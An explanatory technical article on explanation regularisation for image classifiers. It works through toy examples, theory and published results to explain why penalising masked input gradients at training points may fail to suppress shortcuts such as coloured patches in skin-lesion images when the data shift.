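# Why training on feature attributions may fail to suppress shortcuts on out-of-distribution inputs

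## Training a model on its own explanations

Explanation regularisation methods train a machine-learning model using people's marks on the parts of each training example that should not affect the answer. The training procedure penalises the model whenever an explanation of its output gives weight to those parts. The standard example is skin-cancer detection. In *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues used 21,654 images of skin lesions (19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant) from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the benign images also contain a coloured patch, and none of the malignant images do. An ordinary network trained on these images learns to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign, so it misclassifies many benign lesions without a patch. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and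 colleagues measured 96.5% accuracy on benign images with a patch and 55.9% on those without. The patch may not explain the whole gap, since the researchers suspect that the patched images, which show the skin at a smaller scale, are easier to classify anyway.

In this example the patch is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not once the data change. The lesion is the core feature, the one the task is about. A mask is an annotation that marks which features of an example are irrelevant, and for a skin image it covers the patch. Masks don't have to be drawn by hand; Rieger and colleagues used a standard algorithm to cut each image into segments of similar colour, then kept the segments whose average colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone.

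A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it mattered to the model's output. The simplest is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to the input. If the gradient is large at a pixel, a small change to that pixel would change the output a lot.

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training data. In a shortcut shift, the task stays the same but the link between shortcut and label breaks, as it would in a hospital that puts patches on malignant lesions too. A domain shift is a change of data source, for example from film reviews to restaurant reviews, and can alter many properties of the input at once. A mask over a patch directly addresses only the shortcut shift, because it marks one feature to ignore and doesn't change any other difference between two hospitals.

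### The masked gradient penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the method from which most later work starts. They train a network by minimising

L(θ) = Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + λ Σₙ ‖mₙ ⊙ ∇ₓ s(xₙ)‖² + β ‖θ‖²

θ denotes the network's weights, xₙ a training example, yₙ its label and mₙ its mask, which is 1 at every irrelevant feature and 0 elsewhere. The first term is the task loss, cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The second term is the masked gradient penalty. It multiplies the input gradient of an output s at xₙ by the mask, feature by feature, which leaves only the entries for irrelevant features, and sums their squares. The third term is weight decay, which keeps the weights small and so makes the function smoother. The factors λ and β weight the second and third terms. Later papers call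 the method RRR, R3 or Grad-Reg.

Ross and colleagues differentiate an output s equal to the sum, over all classes, of the log predicted probabilities, which they chose because it worked best in practice. A two-class example partly illustrates the effect of this choice. Let p be the probability of one class and z the corresponding log-odds. The gradient of p itself is p(1−p)∇z. When the network classifies an example with p = 0.99, the factor p(1−p) is about 0.01, so a penalty on this gradient would nearly vanish however much the network used the patch. The gradient of log p + log(1−p) is (1−2p)∇z, whose factor has size 0.98 at p = 0.99 and vanishes only at p = 0.5, where the network is undecided. This difference cannot fully explain why the sum works well, because Ross and colleagues found the log-probability of the predicted class alone to be about as good, and its gradient also fades as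 confidence grows.

Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients on irrelevant features but do not require large ones on relevant features, because relevant gradients should be small for examples far from the decision boundary and nobody knows in advance how large they should be elsewhere. They also chose a soft penalty, which discourages the model from using a marked feature, over deleting the feature from the input, because human masks can be imprecise.

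The penalty weight λ is usually chosen to maximize accuracy on held-out validation data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, the most accurate model may be one that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the task loss and the penalty are roughly equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger λ the penalty outweighed the task loss and the model did no better than chance.

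In each training step on the skin images, the program draws a small batch of images with their labels and masks, runs the images through the network and computes the cross-entropy. For each image, it then sums the log-probabilities and differentiates the sum with respect to the pixels, which gives one derivative per pixel and colour channel. It multiplies these derivatives by the mask, which sets those outside the patch to zero. It squares the remaining derivatives, sums them, multiplies the result by λ, and adds this penalty and the weight decay to the cross-entropy. Finally, it differentiates the total with respect to the weights and adjusts them slightly to lower it. Because the total already contains derivatives, this requires second derivatives. Rieger and colleagues point out that even the simplest gradient-based methods more than double the memory needed for training.

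The penalty acts only through gradients at training images that have masks. At test time, the network classifies images without masks or a penalty. The procedure never shows the network the same lesion with a patch of another colour or without the patch.

### Other attributions in the same loss

Most later methods keep this structure and change the attribution. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) write the general form as a task loss plus λ times a loss that compares the model's explanation with a human rationale, the region or words that a person marks as the reason for a label. Rieger and colleagues use contextual decomposition as the explanation. It splits the network's class scores, layer by layer, into a part that comes from a chosen group of features and a remainder, and the loss pushes the part that comes from the patch towards zero. Because the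 split happens during the forward pass, training needs no second derivatives. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) moved the gradient penalty from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses to produce its heatmaps. They also used LIME, which fits a simple model around one input by perturbing it, but they kept it outside the loss. A user marks the components that LIME wrongly shows as relevant, and the program adds copies of the example in which those components vary while the label stays fixed. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) constrain influence functions, which estimate how a change to the training data would alter a prediction. They argue in the abstract that input gradients and many other popular explanations only approximate the decision boundary. For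 a vision transformer, Heo and colleagues tested a version that takes its attribution from the attention map, the weights the network uses to combine parts of the image.

### Four image test sets

The same four image data sets recur throughout this literature. Only one of them contains a shortcut that researchers planted on purpose.

Decoy-MNIST starts from MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. In the original version, Ross and colleagues put a 4×4-pixel grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade is determined by the digit in the training data but is random in the test data. Their network reached 96% test accuracy on plain MNIST but only 55% on the decoy version. With the penalty, and a mask covering the square, its accuracy on the decoy version returned to the level of plain MNIST.

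Papers build this data set differently, and results from one version do not carry over to another. An unregularised network scored 63.9% in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025), which kept the small corner patch, but 15.1% in Heo and colleagues' version. They made the task harder because they had found that all methods did equally well on the original. Their decoy fills half of the image, swaps places with the digit at random, and at test time matches a different, randomly chosen label. They also validated on images with the changed decoy. This avoids the problem with choosing λ described above, but it means that they tuned each method using the shifted data, which a developer who cannot foresee the shift could not do.

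The ISIC results need to be read differently because the usual test set contains no distribution shift. Heo and colleagues split the images at random, so patches appear only on benign lesions in the test data too, and relying on them still helps a model's test accuracy. They therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The ISIC groups are benign with patch, benign without patch, and malignant, while the groups for Decoy-MNIST and the plant images are the classes. They take the worst group's accuracy in each run and then average over runs, so the reported figure can be lower than every group's average accuracy.

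How much the patches harm a classifier also depends on the network and the measure. Rieger and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On patch-free test images, its area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, was 0.87. Removing all patched images from the training data raised this only to 0.88, so by that measure the patches did little harm that a penalty could correct.

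For Plant Phenotyping, Schramowski and colleagues photographed discs cut from sugar-beet leaves, some healthy and some from plants infected with a leaf-spot fungus, on a bed of nutrient agar. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph, reached 99% accuracy, but its Grad-CAM maps showed that it recognised the infected samples by the agar. The penalty mask covers everything except the leaf. No test images free of the shortcut existed, so the team replaced the background of the test images with a constant, and the scores depended heavily on which constant they used. With the average of the background regions, the ordinary network scored 81% and the penalised one 87%. With the average of the full images, the scores were 50% and 82%. The test therefore partly measures how the networks react to an artificial background. On ordinary colour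 images, no setting the team tried made the network ignore the background entirely.

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) adds masks to ImageNet photographs for core features, which are always part of the object, and spurious features, which tend to appear with it, such as fingers next to a band-aid. For each of 232 classes, Singla and Feizi took the five neurons of a separately trained network that contributed most to predicting the class. Crowd workers looked at the images that activated each neuron most strongly and judged whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be spurious. Each neuron's activation maps then served as masks on many further images. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the masks to all 1,000 classes and more than a million images, enough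 to train on, and applied a gradient penalty outside the core regions.

The test on Salient ImageNet adds random noise to parts of each image. Heo and colleagues, who use a subset of six classes, report relative core sensitivity:

RCS = 100 × (a_C − a_S) / (2 min(ā, 1−ā))

Here a_C is the accuracy with noise everywhere outside the core region, a_S is the accuracy with noise everywhere outside the spurious region, and ā is their average. The best value is 100, and 0 means the model is equally accurate with either region left intact. Adding this noise shows what a model depends on, but it does not simulate a new setting in which the shortcut is associated with a different label.

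The figures for networks trained without any penalty show how far the two main comparisons agree on their starting points.

| Data set | Measure (%, except RCS) | Heo and colleagues | Ghitu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST | average / worst-group accuracy | 15.1 / 10.5 | 63.9 / 22.4 |
| ISIC | average / worst-group accuracy | 77.3 / 55.9 | 82.0 / 51.7 |
| Plant Phenotyping | average / worst-group accuracy | 71.3 / 54.8 | 70.8 / 52.5 |
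| Salient ImageNet | average accuracy / RCS | 96.4 / 47.9 | 99.1 / 48.5 |

Except on Decoy-MNIST, the starting points are close together. On Salient ImageNet, the ordinary network already depends more on core regions than on spurious ones.

### The claim about out-of-distribution data

Ross and colleagues reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, then making them match expert knowledge should bring the model's behaviour closer to that knowledge. Rieger and colleagues also assumed that their explanation method was truthful, and Schramowski and colleagues listed faithful explanations among the assumptions that research had not yet established.

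Ghitu and colleagues argue that an input gradient at a single point, combined with a mask, may not reliably suppress a shortcut, because "out-of-distribution data might render the explanations unusable". They observe that a tiny change to the input can drastically alter the gradient in a highly non-linear network, so they penalise the gradient throughout a neighbourhood of each training point.

The claim has two parts, one about the network and one about the attribution. The network may still use the patch on unfamiliar images even though its gradient on the patch was small at every training image, and an attribution computed on an unfamiliar image may be a poor guide to what the network does there. The first can be true without the second, since a network could keep using the patch while its attributions accurately showed that it did. The claim is worded "may not reliably" partly because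 the penalty worked in some cases. It brought the network of Ross and colleagues back to its plain-MNIST accuracy, and in the experiments of Ghitu and colleagues it raised average accuracy on Decoy-MNIST from 63.9% to 92.2%.

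## Why a small gradient at a training point does not limit the model elsewhere

A model's output can depend mostly on a shortcut even if its gradient with respect to that shortcut is zero at every training example. A function of two features is enough to show this.

### A model with zero penalty that fails when the shortcut reverses

Let the label y be −1 or +1. The core feature is x₁ = 0.5y, and in the training data the shortcut is x₂ = y. Suppose that training produces the function

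f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + (3x₂ − x₂³)/2

and that the model predicts the sign of f. On the training data the second term equals y, so f = 1.5y and every prediction is correct. The derivative with respect to the shortcut is

∂f/∂x₂ = 1.5(1 − x₂²)

which is zero at x₂ = 1 and at x₂ = −1. The shortcut takes no other values in training, so the masked gradient penalty is exactly zero, however large its weight λ. This remains true if f is the log-odds and the penalty uses the summed log-probabilities, because the gradient of that sum is a multiple of the gradient of f.

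If the shortcut is reversed at test time, so that x₂ = −y, and the core feature is unchanged, the second term becomes −y. Then f = 0.5y − y = −0.5y, and every prediction is wrong. For an example with y = +1 and the core feature fixed at 0.5, the output changes as follows while the shortcut moves from its training value to −1.

| Shortcut x₂ | Output f | Gradient on x₂ | Gradient on x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
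| 1 (training) | 1.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | 1.13 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | −0.50 | 0 | 1 |

At x₂ = 0, halfway to the reversed end, the gradient on the shortcut is 1.5, larger than the gradient on the core feature. The prediction changes sign at about x₂ = −0.35, and at the reversed end the shortcut gradient is zero again. Someone who computed input gradients for the misclassified test examples would find a gradient of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut, and might conclude that the model ignores the shortcut.

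The linear function x₁ + x₂ gives the same outputs as f on all the training data and all the reversed data. But its gradient on the shortcut is 1 everywhere, so it incurs a penalty at every example, while f incurs none. The penalty therefore favors a model that flattens out at the training values, even if its predictions on these data stay the same.

The function x₁ alone does not depend on the shortcut and also has zero penalty, but it fits the labels less confidently than f. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), is 0.47 per example for x₁ and 0.20 for f. The function 3x₁ would still be correct after the reversal, but it has the same task loss and penalty as f, so neither term favours it. Any preference for 3x₁ has to come from elsewhere, such as weight decay, the architecture or the optimiser's path.

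### Slopes at points and differences between points

To rely on a shortcut is to give different outputs for inputs that differ in the shortcut, such as the same lesion with and without a patch. These inputs can lie far apart. The penalty fixes slopes at sampled points, and the two quantities are related by an integral:

f(x₁, 1) − f(x₁, −1) = ∫ ∂f/∂x₂ dx₂, taken from x₂ = −1 to x₂ = 1

In the example the integral is 2. Moving the core feature across its whole range, from −0.5 to 0.5, changes the output by only 1, so the shortcut has twice the effect. The penalty constrains the slope only at the two ends of the interval.

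Ghitu and colleagues express the same gap with a Taylor expansion. If Δ is a change in the masked features of a training example x, then

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH(x)Δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes. The masked gradient penalty shrinks the middle term and does not touch the last one. In the example the second derivative at x₂ = 1 is −3. Lowering the shortcut by h lowers the output by 1.5h² − 0.5h³, which is 0.015 for h = 0.1 and 2 for h = 2. The penalty thus does protect the model against small changes in the shortcut. Adding or removing a coloured patch is a large change.

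Ross and colleagues knew that input gradients are local, and called them first-order explanations. They still considered them "exactly what is required for constraining the decision boundary", the set of inputs at which the prediction changes, because the gradient is perpendicular to that boundary. This is true only for inputs on the boundary. Elsewhere, the gradient is perpendicular to the contour of equal output through that input, which can run in a different direction from the boundary. At the training points of the example, the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests a boundary that depends on x₁ alone. At the origin, which lies on the boundary, the gradient is (1, 1.5). Ordinary training makes this discrepancy more likely because it pushes examples away from the boundary to reduce the task loss.

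### Saturation

Neural networks also produce flat regions through saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines as the flattening of a model's output around the input. Suppose a model predicts the probability p = σ(6x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which turns log-odds into a probability. As the shortcut x₂ goes from −1 to 1, p goes from 0.0025 to 0.9975. The gradient is 6p(1 − p), which equals 1.5 at the midpoint but only 0.015 at either end, where the training examples lie. Because the penalty squares the gradient, it is about one ten-thousandth as large at a training example as at the midpoint.

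A steeper dependence on the shortcut reduces the penalty further. Increasing the factor from 6 to 12 doubles the gradient at the midpoint to 3 but lowers the gradient at the training points to 0.00007.

The summed log-probabilities that Ross and colleagues differentiate largely avoid this problem at the output of the network: for p = σ(6x₂), their gradient has size 5.97 at the training points. The same flattening can happen inside the network, however, where no choice of output helps. Let the log-odds be

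f = x₁ + 2σ(6x₂) − 1

so that the sigmoid is now a hidden unit. In training f = 1.495y, and with the shortcut reversed f = −0.495y, so again every prediction is wrong. The gradient on the shortcut is 0.03 at the training points and 3 at the midpoint. With a weight of λ = 1,000, which Ross and colleagues used for most of their experiments, a penalty on the gradient of f would cost 0.88 per example. That is enough to matter. But with 12 in place of 6 it would cost 0.00002, and the outputs would hardly change.

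Most of the networks in this literature use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(z, 0), and these can produce gradients of exactly zero. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero although x is responsible for the whole output. Two such units are enough to hide the shortcut:

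f = x₁ + 2 ReLU(x₂ + ½) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − ½) − 1

At x₂ = 1 both units are active and their slopes, 2 and −2, cancel. At x₂ = −1 neither unit is active, so the slope is also zero. Between −½ and ½ only one unit is active, and the slope is 2. The outputs are the same as the cubic's, 1.5y in training and −0.5y after the reversal.

Researchers who design attributions have long known about saturation, and some replaced the slope at a point with a difference between two points. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, proposed DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between the output and the output at a reference input, so it can give a feature a nonzero score even when its gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the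 gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. The scores add up to the difference in output between the two inputs, a property called completeness.

For the cubic, with a baseline of (0, 0) and the training input (0.5, 1), integrated gradients give the core feature 0.5 and the shortcut 1, so a penalty on the shortcut's score would not be zero. If training drove this penalty to zero for both classes in a model that, like the cubic, adds a function of x₁ to a function of x₂, the function of x₂ would take the same value at −1, 0 and 1. Reversing the shortcut would then have no effect, but the output could still change at a value that never occurred in training, such as x₂ = 3. The result also depends on the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggest a black image for image networks, but replacing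 a coloured patch with a black one does not show the skin without a patch.

### How smooth the function has to be

All of these examples need a function that bends between the training values. Heo and colleagues tried to work out how much the success of the penalty depends on ruling such functions out. They consider a regression task with two features, the second of which is the shortcut, and they model the unknown function as a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. They set the covariance between the values at two inputs x and x̃ to

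k(x, x̃) = exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)²/θᵢ²)

The length scale θᵢ determines how far one can move along feature i before the function is likely to change much. Heo and colleagues give each inverse squared length scale, 1/θᵢ², a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, so the expected value of 1/θᵢ² is α/β. A large α/β means short length scales and functions that can bend quickly.

Instead of adding a penalty to a loss, they condition the process on the training labels and on N further observations, namely that ∂f/∂x₂ = 0 at each of the N training points. This corresponds to a penalty that training has reduced to exactly zero. Differentiation is a linear operation, so a Gaussian process can take in observations of gradients together with observations of values, and the average function that results has a closed form. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on how much this function changes when the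 shortcut changes by δ:

f(x + [0, δ]) − f(x) ≥ (2δα/β) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

where Θ leaves out constant factors. The bound grows with α/β. To make the function insensitive to the shortcut, one therefore has to make α/β very small, which means allowing only very smooth functions. In the slides for their conference talk, Heo and colleagues put this as a requirement: the function must be smooth for the penalty on local explanations to apply globally.

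In the paper's model, each feature has its own length scale, so one could solve the problem by smoothing the function along the shortcut alone. Neural networks have no known parameter that controls smoothness for only one feature. In practice, developers therefore smooth the whole function, for instance with weight decay, which risks flattening its response to the core feature too.

In a simple example, a function of one feature has value 1 and slope 0 at its only training point. Under the averaging over length scales that Heo and colleagues use, the predicted value at distance d is (1 + d²/(2β))^(−α). Observing the zero slope does not change this prediction, because the curve already peaks at the training point without it. With α = β = 1, the prediction falls from 1 to 0.33 at a distance of 2. With α = 1 and β = 100, it falls only to 0.98 at the same distance, because the length scale is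 longer.

Theorem 1 proves less about penalised models in general than this reading suggests. It concerns one kind of Gaussian process, which Heo and colleagues chose for ease of analysis. The proof assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance in x₂ between x and every training point, so it covers small changes at unfamiliar inputs, whereas a reversed shortcut is a large change from a familiar one. The bound is also one-sided, and its right-hand side can be negative, in which case the function need not change at all. The derivation has gaps as well. It multiplies inequalities by label-dependent weights that can be negative, which would reverse them, and it holds these weights fixed while averaging over length scales on which they depend. The theorem is better read as an argument that less smoothness leaves more room for the shortcut, not as a demonstration that a penalised model must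 fail.

In an appendix, Heo and colleagues extend the analysis to a two-layer ReLU network whose gradient on the irrelevant features is zero at every training point. They state that moving those features by Δx away from a training point changes the output by an amount of order (‖v‖² + ‖W‖²)‖Δx‖, where W and v are the weights of the first and second layers, but their proof establishes this only as an upper bound, because its final step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The proof sorts the hidden units by whether the move switches them on or off. The slopes of the active units cancel at the training point, as in the two-unit example above, and the cancellation fails once some units switch. However, any two-layer ReLU network satisfies an upper bound of this form, with or without the penalty, because its slope never exceeds ‖v‖‖W‖. Small weights are therefore enough to limit the change, whether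 or not the gradients at the training points are zero.

### A toy network, and cases where the penalty was enough

Heo and colleagues tested the argument with a three-layer feed-forward network on two-dimensional data. The horizontal feature determines the class and the vertical one is irrelevant, so an ideal decision boundary would consist of vertical lines. In their plot, the irrelevant feature ranges from about −20 to 20 and the relevant one from about −3 to 4, which leaves large gaps between training points in the direction the network should ignore.

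In one experiment, a network was trained with the masked gradient penalty at two strengths of weight decay. With a weight decay of 0, the decision boundary was almost vertical near every training point, as the penalty requires, but it curved overall, so the predicted class still depended on the irrelevant feature. With a weight decay of 1, the boundary straightened out. Training on perturbed inputs gave nearly vertical boundaries even without weight decay. The experiment shows that a real network trained by gradient descent can find the kind of solution that the cubic illustrates. However, the evidence is one plot of one data set, with no accuracies or repeated runs, so it does not indicate how often this happens.

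In Heo and colleagues' version of Decoy-MNIST, the size of the gradient at the training points was a very poor guide to accuracy when the decoy changed at test time. The best network trained with the gradient penalty had a median gradient size of 0.0023 on the decoy half of the training images. It reached an average accuracy of 72.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 46.2% after the change. A network trained on perturbed inputs had a median decoy gradient of 6.7, nearly 3,000 times as large, yet it did about as well, at 68.1% and 47.6%. This is partly a matter of scale, because the penalised network also had small gradients on the digit. Its median ratio of decoy gradient to digit gradient was 0.26, compared with 0.05 for the other network. Heo and colleagues attribute this to over-smoothing.

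The experiments of Ross and colleagues are evidence against this. Their method succeeded on the original Decoy-MNIST with a weight decay of only 0.0001. They also built a small tabular data set, Iris-Cancer, by joining measurements of 100 iris flowers to the records of 100 breast tumours, so that species and diagnosis always agreed. Over 350 random splits, an unpenalised network averaged 92% accuracy on test data, and 81% when the team removed the four iris features from the test set. A network trained with the penalty on the iris features was almost equally accurate with and without them. The penalty made the network robust to this large change in the inputs, even though it was applied only at the training points.

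The data may explain some of the difference. In the worked example the shortcut has two values, so one rise between them is enough to exploit it. In the original Decoy-MNIST the grey square has ten shades, spaced 25 apart on a scale from 0 to 255. To use the shade while staying flat at all ten values, a network would need a staircase-like function, with a steep rise between each pair of neighbouring shades. The iris measurements are spread over a range, which also leaves fewer gaps where the function could be steep without being penalised. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it implies that a point penalty works best when the training data cover the range of the shortcut densely, and worst when the shortcut is either present or absent, like a patch on the skin.

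### What a guarantee from learning theory covers

One might reply that learning from a sample always involves a step from particular points to new ones, and that statistical theory says when the step is justified. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, developed such a theory for explanations. They start from a function φ(h, x) that measures how badly a model h violates the constraint on its explanation at the input x. For the method discussed here, φ would be the squared gradient on the masked features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An annotator supplies constraints at k inputs, which come independently from a distribution D. If a model satisfies all of them, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected violation on new inputs from D is at most

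2R_k(G) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2k))

δ is the accepted probability of failure. R_k(G), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the violation functions of the candidate models can match random signs on k points, and is larger for more flexible models. For δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.15 with 100 annotated inputs and 0.05 with 1,000. For a large network, the complexity term may be much larger.

This addresses the concern that a model might have small gradients at the annotated inputs but large ones at other inputs from the same distribution. That problem does not arise in the worked example, where the cubic's expected violation under the training distribution is exactly zero because the distribution contains only the points (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1).

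The guarantee covers D, the distribution that supplied the annotated inputs, but a shift replaces D with a different distribution. If the shortcut were spread evenly between −1 and 1 at test time, the cubic's mean squared gradient with respect to the shortcut would rise from 0 to 1.2, higher than the squared gradient of 1 for the core feature. Part of the guarantee carries over under some mild shifts. If no kind of input becomes more than r times as common, the expected violation grows by a factor of at most r. If 1% of the training examples had a reversed shortcut, a test set in which every example has one would have r = 100. No finite r exists when the training data contain no reversed examples, as with the skin images, where no malignant lesion has a patch.

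Extending the guarantee to the shifted data would not be enough, because the guarantee concerns gradients, not outputs. In the worked example, the cubic has zero gradient with respect to the shortcut at the reversed points, so it satisfies the constraint there, but it gets all of them wrong.

Pukdee and colleagues also bound the classification error, again for new data from D. They prove that the constraint excludes some candidate models, so the learner needs fewer labelled examples to choose among the rest. This benefit shrinks towards zero as the number of labelled examples grows. However, more labelled data from the training distribution would not help with a shortcut that holds throughout it, because the new examples would contain the same shortcut. They mention earlier experiments in which explanation constraints seemed to make models more robust to changed test conditions, but their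 bounds cannot account for that because they assume a single distribution.

Pukdee and colleagues' theorem on two-layer ReLU networks gives conditions under which gradients would determine a function. The model's gradient must be within τ of a target function's gradient almost everywhere, and the loss is infinite wherever it is not. They also assume that the data have positive density in every region into which the ReLU units divide the input space, as a normal distribution would. Under these conditions, each hidden unit must either closely match a unit of the target or have a small weight. The two-unit network described under saturation violates the density assumption, because no training example has a shortcut value between −½ and ½. If some examples did, the constraint would apply to the network's slope of 2 in that interval.

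The theory also assumes that the masks at different inputs are related. Otherwise, satisfying the constraint on a sample would tell us nothing about new inputs. Pukdee and colleagues discuss the MNIST images of Ross and colleagues, where nobody has marked the background of the unseen images. They argue that one can still reason about new images if a simple network could approximate the violation function. Such an approximation is plausible for a background or a coloured patch within one collection of images, but less plausible when the new images come from a second hospital that marks them differently.

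Even without a distribution shift, gradient constraints can generalise poorly in practice. Pukdee and colleagues trained two-layer networks to imitate a randomly generated one, using its exact gradients at 20 points as constraints. They compared their own method with a plain penalty similar to that of Ross and colleagues but without weight decay. Their method alternates between fitting the labels and moving the model towards one that satisfies the constraints, and it also uses 1,000 unlabelled points. On new points from the same normal distribution, the plain penalty produced gradients further from the true ones than their method did. However, 20 points is a small sample, and the experiment constrained the whole gradient rather than a masked part.

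## How attributions change under shifted inputs

An input-gradient attribution computed on one input applies to another only as far as the gradient stays the same between them. If a developer finds that a skin classifier's attributions put little weight on coloured patches in familiar images, they can't assume the same for images from another hospital, where the gradient may differ.

### Gradient fragility

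Gradient fragility is the largest change in the input gradient that a small change of the input can cause. For a model output f, an input x and a radius ε, it is

δ(x, ε) = max ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖, taken over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Ghitu and colleagues take this measure from *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022). If the measure is zero, the model is linear within distance ε of x.

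In a smooth function, fragility comes from curvature, so δ(x, ε) is at most ε times the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives within distance ε of x. For the cubic from the previous section, moving the shortcut by 0.1 from its training value of 1 can change the shortcut gradient from 0 to −0.315.

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear inside each one, so it has no curvature of this kind. Its gradient is constant within a region and jumps at the border. In a two-layer network, crossing the border where a hidden unit switches on changes the gradient by the unit's input weights times its output weight. The two-unit network from the previous section has a border at x₂ = ½, so at the training value x₂ = 1 its fragility is 0 for every radius below 0.5 and 2 for every larger one. Low fragility at one radius therefore may not hold at a larger one. Ghitu and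 colleagues report that typical fragility values are extreme even for small convolutional networks trained without regularisation.

### Changing the explanation while the prediction stays the same

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, exploited this property deliberately. They drew pairs of ImageNet photographs, altered one of them, and used the explanation of the other as a target. If h is the explanation, g the network's output, hᵗ the target explanation and x′ the altered image, they minimised

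‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

over x′ by a few thousand steps of gradient descent. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. Since the second derivatives of a ReLU are zero, the search could not follow the gradient of h directly. The team therefore replaced each ReLU during the search with a softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), which is a rounded version of the same function, and then tested the altered image on the original network.

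They ran this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, using the VGG-16 network. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, but their explanations closely resembled the targets, so a dog photograph could have the explanation of a cat photograph. No predicted class changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Integrated gradients was one of the six methods, so averaging gradients along a path does not remove the problem. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives another example with integrated gradients. After a small perturbation of a flower photograph, only 0.1% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although the network still named the flower correctly.

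Dombrowski and colleagues explain their result through the surface of inputs that share one output value, to which the gradient is perpendicular. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way while the output stays constant. For a softplus network whose gradient does not vanish nearby, they prove that the unit-length gradient n satisfies

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀)

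where d is the distance between p and p₀ along the surface, λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface in the region, and C depends on the weights. As β grows, the softplus approaches a ReLU and the bound grows without limit. Since it is only an upper bound, the evidence that gradients really do turn this much comes from the experiments.

The bound also suggested a remedy: computing the explanation on a copy of the network with β around 1, which recovered the original maps from the altered images. But the predictions still come from the ReLU network, so the smoothed map describes a slightly different function from the one that classifies the image.

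An input gradient at an altered photograph is the correct derivative there, but a poor estimate of the gradient at the original.

### The same classifier with different logit gradients

An attribution can also change when neither the input nor the predictions do. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities e^(zᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). Adding the same quantity to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this quantity can be any function of the input, and that its gradient is added to the gradient of every logit.

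A model with logits (a·x₂, −a·x₂), where x₂ is the shortcut and a is positive, classifies by the shortcut alone. Subtracting a·x₂ from both logits gives (0, −2a·x₂). This leaves the probability of the first class unchanged at σ(2a·x₂), but reduces the gradient of its logit with respect to x₂ from a to 0.

| Function added to both logits | Resulting logits | Gradient of the predicted class's logit, x₂ > 0 | Same gradient, x₂ < 0 |
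|---|---|---|---|
| None | (a·x₂, −a·x₂) | a | −a |
| −a·x₂ | (0, −2a·x₂) | 0 | −2a |
| −a times the absolute value of x₂ | (0, −2a·x₂) if x₂ > 0; (2a·x₂, 0) if x₂ < 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the predicted class's logit is flat at every input except x₂ = 0. A penalty on its gradient would be zero on both training and shifted data, even though the shortcut decides every prediction. An ordinary network can represent this function, because two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. Penalising the gradients of both logits would detect the shortcut, because those gradients always differ by 2a. Penalising the gradients of probabilities or log-probabilities would also detect it, because the added function does not affect them. Ross and colleagues differentiate summed log-probabilities, so their method avoids this particular problem.

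*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect on a VGG19 image network. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of class, while those computed from its probabilities were the same as before the alteration.

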